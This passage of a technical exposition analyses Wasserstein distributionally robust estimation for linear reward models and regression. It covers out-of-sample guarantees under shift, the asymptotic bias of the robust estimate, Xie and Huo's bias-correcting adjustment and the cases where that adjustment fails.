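Gao's bound and the confidence region both apply to new data from the training distribution, not to data from users whose prompts or preferences differ from those of the annotators. Cross-validation has the same limitation if the held-out comparisons come from the same annotators, because it then selects the radius that works best without a shift.

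### What a guarantee under shift requires

Let Q be the distribution met in use and let s be its Wasserstein distance from P*. By the triangle inequality,

W(sample, Q) ≤ W(sample, P*) + s

A ball therefore contains Q if its radius is at least the sampling error plus the size of the shift, s. The same inequality shows that the distance from the sample to Q is at least s minus the sampling error. Since the sampling error vanishes as n grows, a ball with a fixed radius below s will eventually exclude Q. A radius of 1/√n is 0.01 for 10,000 examples and 0.001 for a million, so a developer who sets the radius this way gets less protection against shift as they collect more data.

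As before, the allowance for sampling error can be much smaller than coverage requires. Azizian and colleagues prove that their bound holds for every Q with

s² ≤ δ(δ − ρ)

where ρ is of order 1/√n. If s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, a radius of 0.51 is enough. The bound holds for all such Q simultaneously, so Q may depend on the trained model, as it would if an attacker chose it.

For the linear reward model, we can extend Gao's bound directly, since a type-1 shift of size s raises the expected loss by at most s‖θ‖. Suppose that new users would reverse one judgement in ten, on pairs whose feature differences have length 0.5. Reversing a judgement moves d to −d, a distance of 1, so s is at most 0.1. If ‖θ‖ = 2 and the average training loss is 0.4, the upper bound on the new users' loss is:

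- 0.84 with 10,000 comparisons, of which 0.24 allows for sampling error and 0.2 for the shift;
- 0.62 with a million comparisons;
- 0.60 with unlimited comparisons.

A model that has learned nothing and gives every response the same reward has a loss of 0.69 under any distribution. This is lower than the loss guaranteed from 10,000 comparisons.

Raising the radius δ to cover larger shifts eventually makes the robust estimate useless. Near θ = 0, each unit increase in ‖θ‖ lowers the average logistic loss by at most half the length of the average feature difference, but raises the penalty by δ. Once δ exceeds that half-length, the estimate is exactly zero and the reward model gives every response the same score. If no feature difference is longer than 1, this happens at any radius above 0.5.

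The developer also has to know s, and the training sample contains no information about it. Comparisons from the new users would help, but estimating a Wasserstein distance from two samples has the same problem as coverage, because in 100 dimensions two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. So the developer must assume a value for s or use a transport cost that depends on only a few features.

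### Why the bound does not favour the robust estimate over ERM

All these bounds on the loss hold for every θ in the family, which normally includes the ERM estimate. The robust estimate has the lowest upper bound, but it may not have the lowest loss.

A regression with one feature shows the difference. Let y = x + e, where x and e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the sample be large enough that sampling error is negligible. ERM finds the true coefficient, 1. With a type-2 radius of 0.5 and y held fixed, the robust estimate minimises √(1 + (1 − θ)²) + 0.5|θ|, which gives θ ≈ 0.42. The table compares expected losses, using half the squared error.

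| Distribution of new data | ERM | Robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Random noise with standard deviation 0.5 added to x | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| The shift in the ball that harms ERM most | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Upper bound (worst-case risk) | 1.13 | 0.93 |

The robust estimate has the better guarantee but a higher loss on the training distribution. The higher loss extends beyond this example, since Henry Lam proved that ERM is asymptotically optimal on the training distribution under standard conditions. Gao's bound on how far the robust estimate's loss can exceed the lowest attainable loss shrinks like 1/√n, but it is not a comparison with ERM.

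For a fixed radius, the tutorial by Blanchet and colleagues reports a guarantee that does compare the robust estimate with every other θ. If the data and the losses are bounded and the losses have bounded slope, the robust estimate's worst-case risk over a ball around P* is within order 1/√n of the lowest attainable. But the guarantee compares each θ's risk under its own worst-case distribution, so another θ can still have lower risk under a particular shift. In the regression example, ERM can have lower risk than the robust estimate even when random noise shifts the distribution by the full radius, because the noise is as likely to reduce a residual as to increase it, while the adversary only increases residuals.

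## Why is the robust estimate biased, and how does the adjustment remove the bias?

The robust estimate is biased because it minimises the average loss plus a penalty, and the penalty moves it away from the parameters that fit best. In the regression example with a radius of 0.5, the penalty moved the coefficient from 1 to 0.42. If the radius shrinks like 1/√n, the bias shrinks too, but only as fast as the sampling error, so it stays a fixed number of standard errors however many examples the analyst collects. The adjustment estimates the bias from the training sample and removes it.

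### The central limit theorem

Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss under the training distribution. The ERM estimate differs from θ* by a random error of order 1/√n, where n is the sample size. In large samples, the error multiplied by √n follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix D.

Blanchet and colleagues derived the corresponding result for the robust estimate in their paper on confidence regions, for data without a separate label. Xie and Huo (2023), in *Adjusted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimator in Statistical Learning*, extended it to labelled data by giving label changes an infinite transport cost. With the type-2 distance and a radius of τ/√n, the scaled error converges in distribution:

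√n (θ_robust − θ*) → Normal(−C⁻¹H, D)

The two new quantities are

C = E[∇²_θ ℓ(θ*; z)]

H = τ ∇_θ S(θ*), where S(θ) = √( E‖∇_x ℓ(θ; z)‖² )

C is the curvature of the expected loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θ*. S is the root-mean-square gradient from the gradient penalty, and H is the slope of that penalty with respect to the parameters. The mean −C⁻¹H is the asymptotic bias. The covariance D is the same as for ERM, so the penalty shifts the mean of the error without changing its spread.

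The formula follows from a short calculation. Move the parameters from the ERM estimate by a small vector u. The average loss rises by about ½ uᵀCu, since ERM sits at the bottom of a bowl with curvature C. The penalty changes by about H·u/√n. The sum is lowest at u = −C⁻¹H/√n, which gives

θ_robust ≈ θ_ERM − C⁻¹H/√n

To this order, the displacement is the same for every sample, so it shifts the estimate's mean but not its covariance. Blanchet and colleagues prove this for both the exact robust estimate and the minimiser of the approximate, penalised loss, which differ by less than order 1/√n.

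In the regression example, C = 1 and H = τ, so the formula predicts that the coefficient falls by the radius, from 1 to 0.5. The exact value is 0.42, because a radius of 0.5 is too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate. At a radius of 0.02, the formula and the exact answer agree to three decimal places.

Blanchet and colleagues interpret the bias as a pull towards parameters whose loss is less sensitive to changes in the data. Moving the parameters along −C⁻¹H lowers S, so a small shift in the data raises the loss by less. The bias is a consequence of this protection, which is what the analyst wanted from the robust estimate.

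The theorem requires a loss that is convex in θ and twice differentiable, a unique θ* in the interior of the parameter set, and positive curvature in every direction. The features must have finite variance, and the adversary must be free to move them anywhere. The data may be discrete. Blanchet and colleagues exclude the transport cost that leads to the square-root lasso because its penalty may not be differentiable at θ*.

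The same kind of displacement appears outside regression and classification. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) finds a mean shift in a robust form of principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which data vary most. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) calculates how far the best decision moves in general optimisation problems when the radius is small.

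Minimising the worst-case risk causes the bias, and a different objective over the same ball can avoid it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) studies worst-case regret, which is the largest gap, over distributions in the ball, between the risk of θ and the risk of the best alternative β for that distribution. Moving the data changes the losses of both θ and β, and when β is close to θ these changes nearly cancel in the regret. If ERM has a unique solution, the estimate that minimises worst-case regret therefore needs no first-order departure from it. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) credits Fiechtner and Blanchet with this result and notes that a second-order expansion then governs the regret.

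### A Bradley-Terry example

For a linear reward model, S(θ) is ‖θ‖ times the root mean square of the probabilities that the model assigns to the rejected responses. A change in θ could lower S by shrinking ‖θ‖ or by changing those probabilities. Xie and Huo show that the second effect vanishes at θ* when the logistic model is correct. For any given pair of responses, the contributions from the two possible judgements then cancel on average. What remains is

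H = τ √(E[w]) θ*/‖θ*‖ and C = E[w d dᵀ]

where d is the feature difference and w = σ(θ*·d)(1 − σ(θ*·d)). The weight w is 0.25 when annotators are evenly split and close to zero when they almost always agree.

Suppose that responses differ in a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer cites a source. Then d is +1 or −1, depending on which response has the feature. Let its true weight be 1, so that annotators prefer the response with the feature 73.1% of the time. With τ = 2 and 10,000 comparisons, the radius is 0.02, and the calculation runs as follows:

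- w = 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 for every comparison, so C = 0.197.
- H = 2 × √0.197 = 0.887.
- The asymptotic bias is −0.887/0.197 = −4.51, and dividing by √10,000 gives −0.045.

The robust estimate is therefore centred on 0.955, and the predicted preference probability falls from 0.731 to 0.722.

The standard error of the estimate is only 0.023, so the bias is two standard errors. With a million comparisons, the bias and the standard error are both ten times smaller, so the bias is still two standard errors. The usual 95% confidence interval around the robust estimate would contain the true weight only about 48% of the time. The mean squared error is five times that of ERM.

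Shrinking every reward difference by the same 4.5% has little effect on the policy. The ranking of responses does not change, and because the best policy under the KL penalty depends on the reward divided by β, the effect is the same as raising β by 4.7%.

With several features, the reduction is generally uneven, because C⁻¹ magnifies the pull in directions where the comparisons contain little information. Suppose that 90% of comparisons differ only in a common feature and 10% only in a rare one, again by ±1, and that both true weights are 1. With τ = 2 and a million comparisons, the common feature loses about 0.0035 of its weight and the rare one about 0.032, nine times as much. Annotators would be indifferent between a response with the common feature and one with the rare feature, but the robust reward model scores the first higher, and a policy trained on that model would learn a slight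 preference for it.

The bias is also much larger at the radii that have a proven guarantee. For 10,000 comparisons, Gao's bound for linear reward models required a type-1 radius of about 0.12. The penalty is then 0.12 times ‖θ‖. In the one-feature example, it reduces the predicted probability by exactly 0.12, to 0.611, and the estimated weight from 1 to 0.45.

### Can a penalty improve on ERM without a shift?

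A biased estimate can still be better if its variance is sufficiently lower, and many statisticians defend penalties on these grounds. The covariance in the limit theorem suggests that a small Wasserstein radius does not reduce variance enough, and *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proved a much more general result.

Lam considers any procedure with a tuning parameter λ that gives the ERM estimate at λ = 0 and, for small λ, approximately the ERM estimate plus λK, where K is a fixed vector. Penalised training and robust training with a KL or chi-squared ball both have this form. Lam's corollary for Wasserstein balls covers the type-1 distance and losses that are convex in the data. For the type-2 distance, the theorem of Blanchet and colleagues gives the same form, with the radius as λ and K = −C⁻¹∇S(θ*).

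The comparison is in terms of excess loss, the expected loss on new data from the training distribution minus the lowest attainable. Write Y for the scaled error of ERM and let λ = a/√n. In large samples, n times the excess loss of the modified estimate is

½ YᵀCY + ½ a² KᵀCK + a KᵀCY

The first term is the excess loss of ERM. The second is the loss added by the bias and is never negative. The third can have either sign, but its average is zero for any given value of the first term, because a normal error Y is as likely as −Y. The modified estimate therefore has a higher excess loss on average, and the third term makes that loss more variable.

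In the Bradley-Terry example, the robust estimate does better than ERM on some samples. If ERM overshoots and returns 1.045, the robust estimate is almost exactly right. But ERM is equally likely to return 0.955, and then the robust estimate is about 0.91. On average, the excess loss is 0.00005 for ERM and 0.00025 for the robust estimate. Both are tiny compared with the unavoidable loss of 0.58, so removing the bias matters more here for the accuracy of the parameters than for the loss.

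As with the Wasserstein radius, other rates for λ do no better. Lam concludes that no λ that goes to zero can improve on ERM to first order. This ranking, which economists call second-order stochastic dominance, holds for anyone who prefers lower losses and dislikes variability.

This seems to contradict a classical result that ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm, can always beat least squares with a well-chosen penalty weight. Lam replies that the gain exists but is negligible in large samples. It requires a penalty weight of order 1/n, which lowers the average excess loss by order 1/n², while the excess loss itself is of order 1/n. The same penalty adds random variation of order 1/n^1.5. With n = 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, the gain is 0.00000001, the added variation is 0.000001 and the excess loss is 0.0001.

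Lam's theorem assumes a smooth problem and a fixed number of parameters as the sample grows. Lam lists settings where alternatives can outperform ERM, including small samples, high-dimensional problems with sparse solutions, and losses that are not smooth. A linear reward model with 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons has about 2.4 comparisons per feature, far from the theorem's setting. A penalty may well help such a model even without a shift, in which case removing the penalty's effect could make the model worse. The theorem applies better when a developer fits a few dozen features to many thousands of comparisons.

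### When side information helps

Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, ask what an analyst would need in order to beat ERM in large samples. They study estimates of the form

θ_ERM + A × (1/n) Σᵢ M(θ_ERM; zᵢ)

where M represents some additional information about the problem and the matrix A sets how strongly the estimate responds to it. A first-order improvement means that the average excess loss, which is of order 1/n for ERM, keeps that order but has a smaller constant.

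Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much annotators value length. The developer knows from a much larger set of votes that people in the same population prefer the longer response 60% of the time. In the training sample, the figure is 61%. The sample probably exaggerates how much annotators value length, so the developer can lower the estimated weight on length. In this example, M is the sample's excess over 60%.

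The improvement depends on three conditions. The information must be correct, which means that M averages zero under the training distribution at θ*. M must also be correlated with the error of ERM, after accounting for M being evaluated at the ERM estimate. Finally, the strength of the correction must not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

To see why, let A be a single number λ times the identity matrix. Lam and Wang show that the change in average excess loss is approximately

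½ λ² ‖μ‖² + ρ₁λ/n + ½ ρ₂λ²/n

where μ is the mean of M, ρ₁ is its covariance with the error of ERM and ρ₂ is its variance, all weighted by the curvature of the loss. If μ is zero, the best choice is λ = −ρ₁/ρ₂, which doesn't depend on n and lowers the excess loss by ρ₁²/(2ρ₂n). This is of the same order as the excess loss itself. If μ is not zero, the first term does not shrink with n, so λ must be of order 1/n to keep it under control, and the gain is at most of order 1/n². A general matrix A could in principle cancel a nonzero μ, but Lam and Wang argue that an analyst cannot arrange this from the data alone.

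The method is closely related to control variates, a technique for reducing noise in simulations. An analyst who uses simulation to estimate an unknown average also estimates a second average whose true value is known, and uses the error in the second estimate to correct the first.

Robust training can itself add correct information, but only by luck. Lam and Wang study linear regression with a chi-squared ball, training on either the least or the most favourable distribution in it. With squared loss, the best method in this family gives a first-order improvement when the noise is uniform or Laplace, but not when it is normal. With absolute loss, it gives one when the noise is uniform or normal, but not when it is Laplace. The noise is symmetric in all of the cases that improve, so reweighting the data doesn't change the best parameters. With exponential noise, which is skewed, neither loss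 gives a first-order improvement. The improvements also require a radius that stays constant as n grows, whereas most of the literature recommends one that shrinks.

In the Bradley-Terry example, a Wasserstein ball fails the first condition because its pull is not zero at the true parameters. In Lam and Wang's terms, the ball is incorrect side information. A developer who has only the comparisons, expects no shift and has plenty of data per feature therefore gains no accuracy from the pull and has good reason to remove it.

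### The adjustment

Xie and Huo begin with a theorem that is not specific to robust training. Take any estimate whose scaled error converges to a normal distribution with mean b(θ*) and covariance D. Subtracting b(θ*)/√n from the estimate would centre it correctly, but b(θ*) depends on the unknown parameters and usually on the unknown distribution too. They prove that an approximation bₙ, evaluated at the biased estimate itself, is good enough:

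θ_adjusted = θ_biased − bₙ(θ_biased)/√n

The scaled error of the adjusted estimate then has mean zero and the same covariance D. The approximation must converge to the true bias at θ* and be differentiable near θ*, with a slope that stays bounded as n grows.

Estimating the bias adds noise, but the correction divides that noise by √n. If the error in bₙ is of order 1/√n, it changes the final estimate by an amount of order 1/n, which is negligible next to the sampling error. Xie and Huo also prove that no smooth transformation of the biased estimate has a lower asymptotic mean squared error than their correction, and that every transformation that attains this minimum agrees with theirs at θ* up to terms smaller than 1/√n.

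For the robust estimate, the bias is −C⁻¹H. The plug-in formula replaces expectations under the training distribution with averages over the sample, and θ* with the robust estimate:

θ_adjusted = θ_robust + Cₙ⁻¹Hₙ/√n

For logistic regression, and so for a linear reward model, this becomes

θ_adjusted = θ_robust + (τ/√n) √(w̄) [ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ ]⁻¹ θ_robust/‖θ_robust‖

where wᵢ = σ(θ_robust·dᵢ)(1 − σ(θ_robust·dᵢ)) and w̄ is the average of the wᵢ. In practice, the developer

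1. fits the robust estimate with the chosen τ;
2. calculates the model's preference probability for each training comparison, which gives the wᵢ;
3. averages the wᵢ and the matrices wᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ;
4. solves one system of linear equations and adds the result to the robust estimate.

The labels affect the correction only through the robust estimate. This simplification requires the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. If the model is wrong, for example because annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the general formula still applies, but the developer has to calculate the slope of the gradient penalty from the labelled data.

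In the one-feature example, suppose the robust estimate equals its expected value, 0.955. The weights wᵢ are then 0.201 instead of the true 0.197, so the estimated correction is 0.0446 instead of 0.0451. The adjusted estimate is 0.955 + 0.0446 = 0.9996, and its remaining bias is about a fiftieth of a standard error.

The formula must be well defined before any of this applies. For linear models, Xie and Huo give four conditions:

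- The robust estimate is not zero, as it would be with too large a radius. At zero, the norm penalty has a kink and θ/‖θ‖ has no direction.
- The loss curves upward everywhere as a function of the model's score. The logistic loss does.
- At least one example has a loss that would change if its score changed. This always holds for the logistic loss.
- The feature vectors do not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. For a reward model, this rules out features that always cancel between the two responses, and it requires at least as many comparisons as features.

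Even when the last condition holds, the correction can be inaccurate. If some feature hardly ever differs between responses, the matrix is almost singular, so a small error in the weights produces a large error in the correction.

Given these conditions and slightly more smoothness than the original limit theorem needs, Xie and Huo prove that the adjusted estimate is asymptotically unbiased:

√n (θ_adjusted − θ*) → Normal(0, D)

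The adjustment lowers the asymptotic mean squared error from tr(D) + ‖C⁻¹H‖² to tr(D). In the one-feature example, the error falls from 25.4 to 5.1.

This is also the limiting distribution of the ERM estimate. The robust estimate is approximately the ERM estimate minus C⁻¹H/√n, and the adjustment adds approximately the same vector back, so the adjusted estimate and the ERM estimate on the same sample differ by less than order 1/√n. By Lam's theorem, an estimate without side information could hardly do better in large samples, but a developer could get the same accuracy by running ERM. Any advantage over ERM would have to come from smaller samples or from the guarantees. However, the adjustment gives up the reduced sensitivity to shift, and the adjusted estimate has a looser proven out-of-sample bound than the robust estimate.

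### The simulations

Asymptotic results can be inaccurate for small samples, so Xie and Huo first looked at logistic regression with only 200 examples. The scaled errors of the robust estimate were already approximately normal with a nonzero mean, and a standard test supported the normality.

They then compared the robust and adjusted estimates in logistic and linear regression. Both experiments used two features drawn from a standard normal distribution and a true parameter vector with norm 1. Sample sizes ranged from 500 to 2,000, and τ was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. For each setting, they generated the data five times and measured each estimate's loss and its squared distance from the true parameters.

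The adjusted estimate had the lower mean squared error at every sample size and every value of τ. It was also closer to the truth in the individual linear regression runs and in most of the logistic regression runs. The adjustment generally reduced the loss as well.

The gaps predicted by the limit theorem are large enough to show up in only five repetitions. For these designs, the robust estimate's mean squared error should be about 3 to 9 times that of the adjusted estimate in logistic regression, depending on τ, and about 2 to 5.5 times in linear regression. With τ = 0.5, it would be only about a fifth larger in logistic regression and an eighth larger in linear regression, and five repetitions might not have revealed the difference. The choice of τ therefore favours the adjustment, although the values are not unreasonable for an analyst who wants a confidence region.

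The experiments leave out ERM, so they cannot show whether fitting a robust estimate and then correcting it is more accurate than never adding the penalty. They use two features and at least 500 examples, or at least 250 examples per feature, which is close to the ideal conditions for the theory. All the simulated data come from a single distribution, so the experiments test estimation under the training distribution, which is what Xie and Huo set out to improve.

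## Where does the bias-reduction adjustment fail?

The adjustment returns almost exactly the ERM estimate. It therefore makes the estimate worse wherever robust training had an advantage over ERM, which can happen when the data shift after training or when there are few comparisons per feature. The formula also gives no usable answer in some cases, such as when the reward model's weights are all zero.

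### The adjusted estimate is almost the ERM estimate

The limit theorem of Xie and Huo implies that the adjusted and ERM estimates have the same distribution in large samples. For linear regression, the two estimates are identical in every sample. The derivation below is separate from their analysis but uses only their formula.

The robust estimate minimises r + δ‖θ‖, where r is the root mean squared residual. Setting the derivative to zero gives

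(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ = δ r θ_robust/‖θ_robust‖

where eᵢ is the residual of example i at the robust estimate. Ordinary least squares, which is ERM for the squared loss, leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the features. The left-hand side therefore equals Cₙ(θ_ERM − θ_robust), where Cₙ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. Solving for θ_ERM gives

θ_ERM = θ_robust + δ r Cₙ⁻¹ θ_robust/‖θ_robust‖

The right-hand side is the adjusted estimate. For squared loss, the curvature matrix is Cₙ. Xie and Huo's simplified expression for the slope of the penalty is τ r θ/‖θ‖, where δ = τ/√n. The result holds for any sample size, noise level or radius, as long as Cₙ is invertible and the robust estimate is not zero.

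Xie and Huo's general definition uses the full slope of the gradient penalty on the sample. Under this definition, the adjustment closes only a fraction 1 − δ‖θ_robust‖/r of the gap to least squares. This fraction approaches 1 as the radius shrinks.

For other models, the adjustment is close to one step of Newton's method for minimising a function. Each step approximates the average loss by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the quadratic's minimum. At the robust estimate, the slope of the average loss is approximately −Hₙ/√n, because it balances the slope of the penalty. The Newton step is therefore +Cₙ⁻¹Hₙ/√n, which is the adjustment. Near the minimum of the average loss, each step roughly squares the remaining distance, so a distance of order 1/√n becomes one of order 1/n.

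In the Bradley-Terry example with one yes-or-no feature, where ERM gives a weight of 1, the adjustment still works well at a radius of 0.2, ten times the earlier one. The gradient penalty reduces the weight to 0.60, and the adjustment brings it back to 1.02 with the simplified formula or 0.97 with the general one.

Xie and Huo's simulations left out ERM, but the adjusted estimates in their linear regressions should equal least squares up to numerical error. The experiments in effect compared robust training with least squares on data without a shift.

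### What the adjustment gives up under shift

This example uses the earlier one-feature regression, y = x + e, but with a type-2 radius of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The last row of the table shows each estimate under the shift in the ball that harms it most.

| | Robust estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.686 | 1 |
| Loss without a shift | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Loss under its worst shift | 0.786 | 0.845 |

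The adjustment lowers the loss by 0.049 if nothing shifts and raises it by 0.059 in the worst case. The adjusted and robust estimates have equal loss when the adversary can move the data by about 0.15, or half the radius. A developer who expects a smaller adverse shift than this would do better with the adjusted estimate.

For other smooth losses too, the break-even point is close to half the radius when the radius is small. The robust estimate differs from ERM by −C⁻¹H/√n, which raises the average loss by ½HᵀC⁻¹H/n. It also lowers the gradient penalty by HᵀC⁻¹H/n, twice as much, so the worst-case risk falls by ½HᵀC⁻¹H/n. To first order, robust training therefore raises the loss without a shift by as much as it lowers the loss under the worst shift, and both changes shrink like 1/n.

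With 10,000 examples and τ = 2, the radius in the regression example is 0.02. The worst shift adds about 0.02 to the loss of the ERM estimate, and robust training avoids only 0.0002 of this, so a developer who applies the adjustment loses very little protection. If the radius stays at 0.3, the worst shift adds 0.345 to the ERM loss and robust training avoids 0.059 of it, regardless of sample size.

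Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, likewise describe robust training with a vanishing radius as a way to reduce overfitting rather than handle a sizable shift. They bound the excess loss on a specific target distribution, using the type-1 distance. For ERM, the bound contains L times the distance from the training distribution to the target, where L is the steepest slope of the loss, and they give an example in which this linear dependence can't be improved. For the robust estimate, the bound includes only the distance from the edge of the ball to the target, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius.

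When the adjusted estimate equals the ERM estimate, it has the ERM bound, which depends on the full distance again. Li and colleagues find that robust training with a Wasserstein ball works best when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. The developer also has the most reason to leave the bias in place in that case.

### The out-of-sample guarantee

Xie and Huo prove a guarantee for the adjusted estimate, but it has an additional remainder. Suppose the loss changes by at most h for each unit of change in θ, and the robust estimate already has an out-of-sample guarantee with remainder εₙ. Then, with the same probability,

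expected loss of θ_adjusted ≤ worst-case risk of θ_adjusted + 2h‖θ_adjusted − θ_robust‖ + εₙ

The proof first replaces the adjusted estimate with the robust one, which changes the expected loss by at most h times the distance between them. It then applies the guarantee for the robust estimate and switches back to the adjusted estimate on the right-hand side, which adds the same amount again.

The distance between the estimates is of order 1/√n, the same order as the robustness margin, which is the amount by which the worst-case risk exceeds the average loss. In the one-feature Bradley-Terry example with 10,000 comparisons, the margin is 0.009. If h = 1, the extra remainder is about 0.09, which raises the bound from 0.59 to 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing.

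The guarantee as stated also doesn't cover Xie and Huo's own simulations. They drew features from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no finite h works for either the logistic or the squared loss.

Xie and Huo leave finding a smaller remainder to future work, but Gao's bound in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* already provides one. The bound holds for all θ at once, so it applies directly to the adjusted estimate. The adjusted estimate still has a larger bound than the robust estimate, but in the Bradley-Terry example the difference in worst-case risk is about 0.0002 rather than 0.09.

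The type-2 version of that theorem excludes data with gaps, such as a feature difference that is always +1 or −1. If a small fraction q of the comparisons change from one value to the other, the type-2 distance is of order √q, but the theorem's condition allows only order q. The type-1 version does not exclude such data. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives an alternative bound for every type of Wasserstein ball. Under its assumptions, a radius of order √(log n/n) is enough and the remainder is of order 1/n.

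The bound under shift that Azizian and colleagues prove also covers the adjusted estimate if the theorem's conditions hold, but the limit is higher. In the regression example, it is 0.845 rather than 0.786.

### A radius that shrinks too slowly

Xie and Huo assume a radius of τ/√n. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the bias exceeds the sampling error, and the correction may not remove enough of it. For a radius of order n^(−γ), one Newton step reduces the bias from order n^(−γ) to order n^(−2γ), which is smaller than the sampling error only if γ is greater than 1/4. Measured in units of distance, the radius in Le and Malick's universal bound is of order n^(−1/4), exactly at this limit. With that radius, the adjusted estimate may keep a bias of about the same size as its standard error.

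If the radius is fixed, the general formula leaves a bias that never disappears. In the regression example with a radius of 0.3, this formula gives a slope of 0.94, which closes 80% of the gap to the true slope of 1. The simplified formula gives exactly 1, but only because the loss is quadratic.

### Flat directions and separable data

The adjustment multiplies by the inverse of the curvature matrix, so the average loss has to curve upward in every direction. In a neural network it usually doesn't. For a unit with a ReLU activation, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. The loss is flat along this direction, so the curvature matrix has no inverse, however much data the developer collects.

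If the matrix in the correction is not invertible, a developer could add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. The correction then moves the parameters along the directions that the data determine well but does little along the others, where the bias may be largest. For a model with seven billion parameters, the matrix would also have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the developer would have to approximate the correction without storing the matrix. And because the loss of a deep network is not convex, several sets of parameters may minimize it, and the bias is then not well defined.

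Linear models also have flat directions when there are more features than examples. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that in this case, with a small enough radius, the robust estimate is the shortest parameter vector that fits every training example exactly. This vector also minimises the average loss, so it is an ERM solution. Its residuals are all zero, so one of Xie and Huo's existence conditions fails, because that condition requires some example to have a loss that would change with its score.

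Logistic regression has a different problem when the data are separable, meaning that some θ scores the preferred response higher in every comparison. Doubling that θ always lowers the average loss, so ERM has no finite solution for the adjustment to move towards. The data are always separable when the feature differences are linearly independent, because some θ then gives every comparison a reward difference of 1.

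Suppose again that there is one yes-or-no feature, and that every annotator in the sample preferred the response with it. Only the penalty then keeps the weight finite. With a type-2 radius of 0.1, the robust weight is about 6, which gives the preferred response a probability of 99.75%. The adjustment raises the weight to about 8 and the probability to 99.97%. The data contain no evidence for 8 over 6, and in a reward model the larger weight makes the policy optimize harder for the feature.

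### Weights at zero

The adjustment is undefined when the robust estimate is exactly zero, which happens in the regression example once the radius exceeds 0.707. At a radius of 0.70, the robust slope is still 0.02, and the simplified adjustment changes it to 1. Stefansson and colleagues prove that large radii give a zero solution for every Wasserstein distance from type 2 to type ∞. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a similar threshold for another quadratic problem.

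The limit theorem also fails if the true parameters are all zero, even with a small radius. In a regression with one standard normal feature that has no effect on y, the robust slope is exactly zero in about 95% of large samples when τ = 2. In the other 5%, the adjustment returns the least-squares slope, which is then at least two standard errors from zero. An analyst who reported the adjusted estimate whenever it existed would therefore report only slopes that were large by chance.

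With the Euclidean distance, this problem arises only when every weight is zero. If the adversary can instead change each feature of each example by up to δ, it arises for each weight separately, because the penalty is then proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and has a kink wherever one of them is zero. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) studies this kind of adversarial training. The size of δ matters in the same way as the radius of a Wasserstein ball, but when δ is of order 1/√n, the biased estimate also sets truly zero weights to exactly zero with a probability that stays positive as n grows.

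Even then, the set of nonzero weights is wrong with a probability that does not go to zero. Xie and Huo therefore remove the bias in a different way. They first run ERM, then train against an adversary who can change feature j by up to δ divided by the size of its ERM weight. Features with small ERM weights face large perturbations, which push their weights to zero, while features with large weights face small perturbations.

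If δ shrinks faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n, this method is asymptotically unbiased and correctly identifies which weights are nonzero with probability approaching one. In linear regression with standard normal features, its total variance is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, while ERM's is proportional to the total number of weights. With three nonzero weights out of ten, its variance is 70% lower than ERM's. The gain comes from the kinks, so it is consistent with Lam's impossibility theorem, which applies to smooth problems. But the method is unbiased for the nonzero weights only because the perturbations of their features vanish so quickly, so it gives no lasting protection against shift in those features either.

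The evidence from Xie and Huo's simulations is mixed. In a linear regression with three nonzero weights out of ten, the two-step method had an estimation error of 0.161 with 100 examples, compared with 0.090 for ordinary adversarial training with δ = 1/n, which is close to ERM. With 1,000 examples, the two-step method had the smaller error, 0.025 compared with 0.030. Textbook theory predicts an error of only about 0.01 for least squares in this design at that sample size, so numerical error may account for much of both of these errors.

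### A model that does not fit

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the adjustment's target, θ*, describes how annotators judge any pair of responses, but otherwise it also depends on which pairs the developer showed them.

Suppose that annotators prefer the response with more cited sources 73.1% of the time, whether it has one more source or two more. A linear reward can't represent this, because it makes the second source count as much as the first. The best weight therefore changes with the mix of comparisons, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same. It is 0.61 per source if half of the comparisons differ by one source and half by two, and 0.87 if 90% differ by one source and 10% by two.

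With 10,000 comparisons, an even split and τ = 2, the adjustment adds about 0.02 to the weight, while a change in the mix of responses can move the target by more than ten times as much. Xie and Huo justify the simplified formula only for a correct logistic model, but using it matters much less because it changes the size of the correction by about 1%. For squared loss, the simplification is always valid because it relies on the same condition that defines θ*.

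### Few comparisons per feature

The theory behind the adjustment keeps the number of features fixed as the sample grows. Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, let the two grow in proportion instead. They show that the squared error of the robust estimate then converges to a fixed value, found by solving an optimisation problem in at most four variables. In their simulations, this value was a good guide to the best radius with as few as 500 features, even when the features were not normally distributed.

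For squared loss, ridge regression offers a simple way to see what the adjustment does in this setting. The condition that defines the robust estimate can be rewritten as

(Cₙ + μI) θ_robust = Cₙ θ_ERM, with μ = δ r/‖θ_robust‖

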